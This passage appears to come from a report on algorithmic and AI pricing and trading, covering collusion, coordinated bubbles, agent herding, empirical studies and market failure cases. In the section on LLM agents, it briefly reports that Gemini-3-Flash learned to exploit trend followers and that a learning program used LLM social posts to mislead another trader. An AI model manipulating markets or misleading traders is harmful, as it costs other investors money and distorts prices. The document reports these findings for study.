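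The experiment had no human traders. Galanis cites earlier studies in which most people managed at most two steps of this kind of reasoning, so people would probably fail at the hardest level too. The agents did not improve when they received a summary of what had and hadn't helped in earlier markets. This was a limited test of whether they can correct course, because the summary contained general findings rather than a record of each agent's own mistakes.

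### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders who know more than the rest of the market face the same kind of choice as the two cafés. Suppose two funds know that a share trading at £100 is worth £110, and every 1,000 shares either fund buys raises the price both pay by £1. If each buys 3,333 shares, the price rises to about £106.67 and each gains about £11,100, and neither can gain more by changing only its own order. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises to £105 and each gains £12,500. But a fund that bought 3,750 while the other bought 2,500 would gain about £14,100, so both are tempted to buy more.

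In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways that programs trained by reinforcement learning can keep holding back in their trading without any agreement, communication or intent.

In the first, which the researchers call "artificial intelligence", the programs trade moderately as long as the price moves as expected. An unexpectedly large move suggests that someone has traded too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively, which removes the profit from trading more than the others. This resembles the price wars between Q-learning sellers, except that a trader sees only the price and has to infer from it what its rivals did.

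The second, called "artificial stupidity", arises when there is a lot of random trading by others, according to slides by Goldstein (2026). An aggressive trade that is profitable on average can then lose money through bad luck, and the program lowers its estimate of that strategy and stops using it. Such programs usually experiment less as they learn, as Goldstein notes, so the program may never correct that estimate. Fortune (2025) reports that the programs kept trading cautiously even when aggressive trades would have been more profitable. If all of them wrongly give up aggressive trading, they all earn more than they would by competing.

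In the example, the price ends £5 below the share's value instead of £3.33 below, so anyone who sells to the funds gets less, and anyone who uses the price to judge the share's value gets a less accurate estimate. Goldstein also reports lower liquidity, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else. In the second case, a regulator checking whether the programs punish rivals would find no punishment. Making the programs keep experimenting might help in that case, as it did for the simulated sellers who misjudged demand, but it would cost their owners money.

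### Bubbles made on purpose

Prices move too little when trading programs hold back, but programs that plan ahead may make them move too much. A newer paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji studies traders that consider how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covered the paper in October.

The abstract of Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with a few well-informed speculators and many trend followers, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Suppose a share is worth £100. The speculators buy together at an average of £102, the rise attracts trend followers, and the speculators sell to them at an average of £108. When the price returns to £100, the speculators have gained £6 a share and the trend followers have lost £8.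 The same method works in reverse, with a slump instead of a bubble. According to Goldstein, learning programs discover how to coordinate both the rise and the sudden sale, which makes prices more volatile.

The scheme works only if other traders can't stop it. Arbitrageurs who know that the share is worth £100 could sell at £108 and push the price back down, but in the model they have limited means. There must also be few enough speculators for them to coordinate. The research shows that planning programs can learn the scheme under those conditions, but not how often real markets meet them.

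LLM agents could become victims of the speculators. The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected rising prices to keep rising, which is the habit the speculators exploit. Gemini-3-Flash learned to profit from trend followers without being told to manipulate anyone. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulation in which a learning program also controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. The program learned to mislead a trader that relied on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about half.

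The same survey cites experiments at the Federal Reserve in which LLM agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Agents that ignore the crowd would be harder to exploit in this way.

### Everyone's agent sells on the same day

A market can also fall sharply without a bubble or a scheme if many accounts follow rules that make them sell at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage savings for large numbers of clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check every day and trades immediately.

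Two rules in the risk check cause the trouble. Half the agents use the first, which aims for a fixed level of volatility. If a client has 60% of her money in shares and her portfolio becomes twice as volatile as her target, the agent cuts her shares to 30%. The second, which 30% of the agents use, halves a client's holdings when her portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Both rules are sensible for one client, but if many agents apply them on the same day, their sales lower the price and raise volatility, which leads to more sales.

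Suppose every 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further κ%. Then:

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, a first fall of 2% grows to 4%, and with κ = 0.8 it grows to 10%. At κ = 1, the price would never stop falling. The full simulation stays well away from that point because it assumes that selling four times as much only doubles the price fall.

Kohli based the simulated market on 8,312 days of returns for 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The AI providers' market shares come from usage figures, in which one chatbot has 80.5% of the chatbot market. Nobody knows how much of the stock market such agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%. The main measure is the five-day fall that the agents alone cause in the worst 1% of cases. It is at least 0.6% when agents hold 1% of the market, 1.4% when they hold 5% and 2.2% when they hold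 15%. These falls are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once a month, with different clients on different days.

When Kohli replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to the 2020 crash's fall of about 40%. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought again as volatility subsided, so the lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

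The simulation also compares safeguards, with agents holding 5% of the market:

| Safeguard | Change in the size of severe agent-caused falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | 0% |
| Views tailored more to each client | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
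| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Combining the three safeguards had no measurable cost for clients. The cap, which works like a circuit breaker that applies only to agents, took effect on about 15% of days when used alone but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two. Large random changes to agents' views made them trade constantly and cost clients about 2.3% a year. Of the safeguards, different limits work best for agents that target volatility, and slower trading works best for agents that sell after losses.

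Adding more AI providers doesn't help, which is surprising because the agents' views are so similar that, by the formula for correlated errors, they amount to about two independent investors. Kohli's explanation is that views mostly move money from one share to another, which crowds particular shares but doesn't make agents sell the whole market. But if the models all became pessimistic about shares in general, everyone would sell. Kohli finds something like this when false news affects agents' forecasts. A fault at a provider serving 80% of agents caused a fall of about 1%, compared with 0.2% when the provider was one of ten equal ones. Having several providers therefore protects against one provider's mistake, but not against risk rules that all react to the same fall.

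The agents in this model follow fixed rules and are not real language models. The model also leaves out investors who see the forced selling coming, who could soften the fall by buying cheaply or worsen it by selling first. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the percentages. The combined safeguards cut severe falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

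Ordinary volatility figures would not reveal the problem. Over ten simulated years, the market's volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of it. Kohli proposes an index that combines the total trading of all agents with public prices. Across 240 simulated economies, this index explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, on a logarithmic scale, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. A regulator could calculate the index without seeing any client's trades, because trading platforms would only need to share totals. No such totals exist yet for real agents, and none of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* measured herding among agents that trade in live markets.

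## Statistical studies of deployed systems

Economists who study working markets, such as Germany's petrol stations or the New York Stock Exchange, have to estimate what would have happened without the software, because they can't remove it and run the market again as they could in a simulation. Simple comparisons can mislead them. If petrol stations with pricing software earn more per litre than stations without it, the software may be the reason, or better-run stations may have bought it sooner.

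Economists often deal with this by looking for an "instrument", something that pushed some firms to adopt the software but did not otherwise affect their results. Suppose a fuel brand helps all its stations pay for a pricing program. A station in Kassel then adopts it for reasons unrelated to its manager or to the supermarket that has just opened next door, almost as if it had been chosen at random. This is weaker evidence than the random assignment in the field trials, because nobody can prove that the instrument had no other effect on results. But a study of this kind can cover a whole market for years, including competitors and customers.

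### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations before and after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred which ones had from their prices.

Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how the researchers identified stations that had adopted algorithmic pricing. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly they reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer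 of 2017, which fits the vendors' marketing material.

The instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because brands have helped their stations pay for new technology before. By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. (For fuel, the margin is the gap between the retail and wholesale prices.)

A higher margin doesn't have to mean weaker competition, since the software might simply predict demand better. But in that case a station with no rivals should gain too. These are the results from a January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021):

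| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | no significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

The published paper has the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted. Clark and Ershov report that margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted. In the draft, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

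The timing also suggests that the programs affected competition. Better forecasts should raise margins almost at once, but margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. By then, each station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price rises hadn't changed. Q-learning programs in simulated markets also needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

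The size of the average effect is less certain than the pattern in the table. The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average rise in margins of only 9%. A brand might also have changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software. A policy that raised margins everywhere would have raised them at stations without rivals too, but a policy of matching rivals' prices could produce exactly the pattern in the table. Shell, one of the two largest brands, had introduced price matching in 2015. A second instrument in the draft, the quality of local broadband, partly answers this objection because it doesn't depend on the brand. It gave similar but somewhat larger effects.

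Germany was an unusually easy place for pricing programs to learn. Since 2013, fuel stations there have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so a program can detect almost immediately when a rival has undercut its station.

### Fast sellers and slow sellers

A station has little reason to cut its price if its rival's program will match the cut within minutes, even if neither program has learned to collude. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) develops this idea and tests it on online retailers.

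"Competition in Pricing Algorithms" tracked hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two once a week, early on Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

Two bakeries show why a difference in speed can raise prices. They have the same costs and customers as the bakeries in the earlier example, so each charges £2 and earns £160 a day if they choose prices at the same moment. Now one of them installs a program that sees the other's price and immediately picks the most profitable reply:

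fast bakery's price = £1.50 + slow bakery's price / 4

The slow bakery now gains less from a price cut, because the program follows every 10p cut with a 2.5p cut. The slow bakery's most profitable price is about £2.14, and the program then sets the fast bakery's price at £2.04. The slow bakery earns £160.71 and the fast one £165.77. Both earn more than before, and the faster seller is cheaper, as in the data. Customers pay more at both shops, although neither bakery has agreed to anything or threatened to punish the other.

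Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers' prices and market shares. They estimated that prices were 5% higher, profits 10% higher and customers' gains from buying 4% lower than if all five had set prices simultaneously. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the model. The 30% price gap does not measure the effect of speed, because retailers also differ in delivery, convenience and customer loyalty.

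*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a later paper without market data, shows that a fast seller can push prices much higher if it also commits to a rule for a long time. Suppose the fast bakery's program always matches the slow bakery's price at once. The slow bakery now loses only two sales, instead of four, for each 10p it adds, so its most profitable price is £3, the monopoly price. It can find that price just by noticing which prices earn more, without planning ahead or understanding its rival's program. In some versions of the model, customers do worse than they would under collusion.

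The best evidence on whether this mechanism operates in real markets comes from an Australian antitrust case about shared data. In Melbourne, six large petrol retailers used a private platform that showed them each other's prices at every station in near real time. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by the economist David Byrne, who found that the retailers used the platform to coordinate, raising margins by about 30% over seven years. Firms that can watch each other this closely don't need a learning algorithm to keep prices high.

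After a legal settlement, one of the six, Coles, lost its access. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals*, spotters still recorded one price a day at three quarters of Coles's stations, so its rivals could follow Coles's prices much better than Coles could follow theirs. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that price competition weakened and margins rose, although one might expect this unequal information to make coordination harder.

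Their explanation is that a retailer that can't see its rivals' prices is committed to its own, much like the slow bakery. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of online shops, because a legal settlement changed the information Coles had while the stations and their customers stayed the same. Although it is a single event in a single industry, it gives regulators a reason to be cautious about slowing down only some sellers in a market, since a difference in speed can itself raise prices.

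### Apartment rents in the United States

American landlords provide the largest test of what happens when competitors use the same pricing software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compiled rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, those companies managed 34% of the 7.2 million apartments in the data.

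The two main programs were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. After that, over 95% of users were RealPage customers. The 50 largest management companies run only about 23% of American apartments, so the supply of software is far more concentrated than the management of buildings. Managers can change the rents the software recommends, but they reportedly accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations.

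Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish two things the software might do. It might help each landlord respond faster to demand, or it might coordinate landlords by recommending the rents that are best for all its users together. In a recession, faster responses would lead to lower rents and coordination would lead to higher ones.

One study compared buildings that used rent-setting software with similarly priced buildings in the same metropolitan area that didn't, and followed each building over time. In 2009, during the recession, users charged nearly 4% less than non-users. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged about 2.7% more and had slightly more empty apartments. Coordination among landlords can't explain the lower rents in 2009, so the software made rents more responsive to market conditions.

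The size of the 2009 effect is uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a rent reduction of about 16% when they used an instrument based on how common the software was in the other cities where a management company operated. In their main estimate, the increase in occupancy that should have accompanied lower rents was also too small to distinguish from chance.

Coordination is harder to detect because in a boom it has the same effect as a faster response. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods. Where the share of apartments using the same program was ten percentage points higher, its users charged 0.4% to 0.7% more and had roughly half a percentage point more of their apartments empty. Rising demand would also have raised rents, but it would have filled apartments. The share using the other program had no clear effect, which is consistent with each program coordinating only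 its own customers. However, higher costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern.

To deal with this, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments and used the estimates to calculate the markup a landlord would add under each theory. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,800. If competition implies a markup of $500, the cost must be $1,300, and if coordination implies a markup of $525, the cost must be $1,275. Under the correct theory, the implied costs shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, because those buildings affect competition but not costs such as boiler repairs. For the years before the merger, coordination within each program fitted the data significantly better than competition. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two programs, and the comparison with full coordination after the merger was inconclusive.

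The estimated extra markup was about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent in those ten cities. Across the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, that comes to about $1.25 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim give a total of $1.5 billion, which doesn't match their monthly figure. If the merged company had coordinated all its customers, the markup would have been about $53 a month.

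The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also isolates the effect of coordination and gives a higher estimate. It put the cost at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* by NLIHC, an American housing advocacy group. Neither estimate measures the software's overall effect on renters, who also benefited from faster rent cuts in the recession.

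PYMNTS published an argument, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, for why the effect might be as small as $25. A landlord whose building is almost full can't take in many renters who leave a more expensive building nearby. Nearly full buildings therefore compete only weakly to begin with, so landlords gain little by coordinating.

The test also does not show how rents came to be coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs. RealPage may have designed its software to maximize landlords' joint profit, or the software may have misestimated demand in the way that raised prices in simulations by Baek and colleagues. Landlords who pool data may also charge different rents because they are better informed. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate that effect from collusion.

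The courts haven't resolved the question either. RealPage settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal court has now approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right, according to Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

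### Share trading in calm and in stress

The standard measure of cost in share trading is the spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can immediately buy a share and the price at which she can sell it. If prices don't move, an investor who buys and then sells 1,000 shares loses $40 at a spread of 4 cents and $30 at a spread of 3 cents.

Programs trade more when spreads are narrow, so a simple comparison can't show whether the programs narrow spreads. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, addressed this by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003, the exchange began publishing its best prices automatically instead of having clerks post them. This helped trading programs, which need fast feedback, and the exchange introduced it for some shares earlier than for others. As algorithmic trading in a share increased,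 its spread narrowed. The effect was clear for large companies but not for small ones.

In *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2021) studied 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011. Their instrument for algorithmic trading was the date when an exchange first let traders put their computers next to its own, which saves fractions of a second. More algorithmic trading made shares cheaper to trade and helped prices reflect information better, but it also increased short-term volatility.

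The programs' behaviour matters more in a sudden fall than on an average day. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, are usually not obliged to keep trading. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard and colleagues, 2018) examined the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price changes on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009. When a single share plunged, high-frequency traders on average bought what others were selling, which cushioned the fall. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they provided. The study found little evidence that they caused the extreme movements.

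Risk may explain the difference. A firm that buys one falling share adds a small amount to a large portfolio. If it buys forty in the same minute, they may all lose money together, so it stops buying or starts selling. Kohli's simulated savings agents sold for a similar reason, because their risk limits all reacted to the same fall. The programs are therefore least helpful in a general panic, and we can learn little about such events from the average spread on an ordinary day. The crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, was a far larger panic of this kind.

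More recent evidence suggests that traders waste some of the gains from automation on competing for speed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, which identify both the winners and losers of races to trade at the same outdated price. These races occurred about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and made up about 20% of trading volume.

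They estimated that ending these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. The races cost other investors about £50 for every £1 million traded, which is small for any one investor and doesn't contradict the finding that algorithms made trading cheaper than it had been with clerks. But it suggests that an exchange could make trading cheaper still, for example by handling orders in batches so that a tiny lead in speed no longer matters.

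### Analysts and savers

Trading programs mostly decide when and how to trade. Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, tested whether software can also estimate what a share is worth. They trained an "AI analyst" on company reports, industry trends and economic data, and compared its predictions with human analysts' published price targets.

The AI analyst was more accurate than most of the human analysts. It did best when there was a lot of information and most of it was public. The human analysts did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lies largely in intangible assets, such as brands or patents. Combining the AI with human analysts improved accuracy over the AI alone and greatly reduced extreme errors.

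As in the field trials, people did best where they were likely to have information the software didn't. The value of a company close to bankruptcy, for example, may depend on what its bankers will accept. The study did not test the software in a live market, though. If many investors had followed its predictions, prices would have adjusted and the predictions would have become less profitable.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied private savers at an Indian brokerage that offered an automated tool for building a better-balanced portfolio of shares. The tool calculated the trades, which clients had to approve but could then carry out almost at once.

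Clients who adopted the tool already traded more and had earned better returns, so comparing them with other clients would have made the tool look more effective than it was. The brokerage had telephoned clients to promote the tool, so the researchers compared clients who answered with clients who didn't. Whether someone answers a particular call is partly luck, though people who often answer may differ from people who rarely do.

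The benefits depended on how many stocks clients owned before adopting the tool. Those with fewer than five ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Those with more than ten traded more afterward, but their average performance didn't improve.

The formula for shared errors also shows why diversifying helps clients with few shares more than clients with many. Suppose each share has a volatility of 40% a year and the correlation between any two shares is 0.3. Going from 3 shares to 15 lowers the volatility of an evenly split portfolio from about 29% to 24%, while going from 12 to 20 lowers it only from about 24% to 23%. A client who already owns 12 shares therefore gains little from diversifying further, but still pays any commission on the extra trades.

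The tool also reduced, but didn't eliminate, several biases among all groups, including selling winners too early and chasing trends. It benefited some clients greatly and others not at all, which an average across all clients would have hidden. A brokerage that earns commissions has a reason to recommend such a tool to active traders, who gain the least from it.

### How far the findings apply to LLM agents

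None of the systems in these studies was an LLM agent, but some of the findings should carry over because they depend on the market and not on how the software reaches its decisions. If a shopkeeper tells an LLM agent to match her rival's price within a minute, the rival has as little reason to cut prices as it would against a simple program. Likewise, if competing landlords all take advice from one vendor, replacing the vendor's formula with a language model would still leave one company advising them from their pooled data.

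The German margins are a poorer guide to how quickly prices might rise. They took about a year to rise, which would give a regulator some warning. LLM agents in simulated markets charged high prices within a few hundred rounds, without earlier training on those markets, so a regulator might have much less time to notice.

High-frequency trading is a poor guide to language models in other ways. A language model takes far longer to answer than the few millionths of a second that a race on the London exchange lasts, so it can't replace the programs that compete in these races, though it could choose the strategy they follow. A language model that reads the news may also affect markets over hours or days, which studies of ten-second price changes don't cover.

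Testing an LLM as an analyst is also harder than testing the older kind of software. Cao and colleagues could restrict their machine to information available on the day of each forecast. An LLM's training data may include reports of a company's later collapse, so a correct "forecast" of that collapse is not evidence that the LLM can predict one. A fair test has to use events that happened after training ended, which leaves much less data.

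Statistical studies lag well behind the technology. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 paper uses rents up to 2019, and the Australian study published in 2025 uses petrol prices up to 2017. Developers now replace their models every few months, so an agent may be obsolete before economists have enough data to judge it. Economists also have little to measure so far, because few British financial firms let agents trade or make payments. Researchers could work faster if firms recorded when an agent took over a decision and which model it used. The German team had to infer adoption from sudden changes in prices, which would be harder with agents whose behaviour changes with every update.

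## Case reports: automated and human errors in real markets

When a trading system fails badly, regulators can demand evidence that economists rarely get, such as internal emails, software settings and the exact second of each order. Their reports can explain one loss in far more detail than a statistical study of a whole market could. Readers can compare the cases by what started the trouble, how fast the losses grew, who noticed and what stopped it. The software in these cases predates LLM agents, but an agent with access to a market could fail in most of the same ways.

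### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value was briefly lost, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index soon recovered most of the fall. The US futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not publish the main findings of their joint inquiry, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, until 30 September.

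According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when traders were already nervous. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and selling it protects shareholders against a fall in the market. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was completed.

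Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves, volume might rise to 50,000 and the program would sell 4,500, even though nobody new wants to own any. The official inquiry found this kind of trading shortly before the low point, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

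By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account in this market to find out why so few traders would hold them. The 16 busiest intermediaries, which they call High Frequency Traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. These firms buy to resell soon, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts while long-term buyers stayed away.

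At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that just before that, the price had dropped 12.75 points, over 1%, in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise as buyers came back. The mutual fund's program went on selling for several more minutes while the price recovered, so its sales alone can't explain how far the price had fallen.

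Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

### The dispute over the cause

James Angel, a finance professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2010), blamed "sloppy order execution" by the seller. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day and buyers were already scarce. In 2015, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation (Encyclopedia.pub). Just before the crash, he had placed thousands of orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes other traders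 believe that many people want to sell. He later pleaded guilty.

These explanations are compatible, because a large sale does more damage in a market with few buyers, and fake sell orders can drive buyers away. But they imply different remedies. If the seller was careless, firms need better execution programs, but if buyers had already withdrawn, the next large order could cause a similar crash even with a better program.

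Kirilenko and colleagues also tested the popular suspicion that high-frequency traders' programs had malfunctioned. They compared how the programs' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before, and found that this relationship did not change as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply, but they often sold quickly on calm days too. A firm that had tested its own program for abnormal behaviour would have found none, because the danger came from ordinary behaviour in a market with hardly any buyers.

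The official inquiry drew partly on an early version of this paper, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would be.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

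The fault began with old code in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work.

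From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg then kept sending new orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

Over 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

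At the open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million a second that morning, so an automatic block could have stopped the router almost immediately. The account also held trades from several sources, and staff couldn't work out where the new ones were coming from.

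Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept running, although they could have stopped it without understanding the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Zillow's unsold houses

Mistakes can also build up over months. The American property website Zillow started buying houses directly from owners in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell the houses within a few months. It based its offers on software estimates of what each house would sell for. Zillow bought about 3,800 houses in the second quarter of 2021 and about 9,700 in the third, when it sold only about 3,000. In November it said it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its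 houses by $304 million and expected to lose at least another $240 million on houses it had already agreed to buy.

Zillow used the model to forecast resale prices, and its estimates turned out too high after house prices rose at record speed and then slowed. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. Zillow also discovered its errors late, because it could measure the true error on a house only when the house sold, and by then it had bought thousands more. Corrections based on old information tend to come too late and be too large.

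Management decided how much to risk on those forecasts. Even an unbiased forecast can lose money in this business, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If 80% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, Zillow overpays by $9,000 on the average house it buys. A buyer can protect itself by offering less, or by buying slowly until it knows how the first houses sold. Zillow instead bought two and a half times as many houses in one quarter as it had in the quarter before.

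In October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy houses, citing a backlog of renovations. Contracts it had already signed still obliged it to buy thousands of houses. Switching off a pricing model doesn't always stop the losses, because a company can't easily get out of a signed house purchase.

### A mistyped order at Citigroup

The clearest human counterpart is an order that a Citigroup trader in London entered on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

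A data feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price, and the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right. At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings the system allowed traders to override. A final window showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

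Automated controls stopped most of the mistake before and after that click:

| What happened to the order | Amount |
|---|---|
| The trader's intended sale | $0.058 billion |
| The order as entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits on single shares | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after selling began | $163 billion |
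| Still free to sell when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold by then | $1.4 billion |

(The $1.4 billion includes some sales from orders that the controls later suspended.)

The selling program also helped because it was designed to spread the order over the whole day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting to see that the desk would gain if shares rose, and saw a large and growing position in the opposite direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The selling had lasted almost 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million, about $3.5 million a minute.

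The error also hurt other traders. According to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), share indices in Denmark, Finland and Sweden fell by about 6.5%, 7% and 8%, and the drop lasted about seven minutes. The exchange's disciplinary committee saw no reason to doubt that the trader's actions and Citigroup's weak controls were the main cause. A human error therefore caused a small flash crash, but only because a program executed the order across 13 countries at once.

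The staff monitoring for such errors did not help stop it. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, explains that the usual monitoring team was on scheduled leave and its replacement did not react to 284 alerts. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. That team emailed at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

| Case | What started it | Who or what noticed | What stopped it | Duration |
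|---|---|---|---|---|
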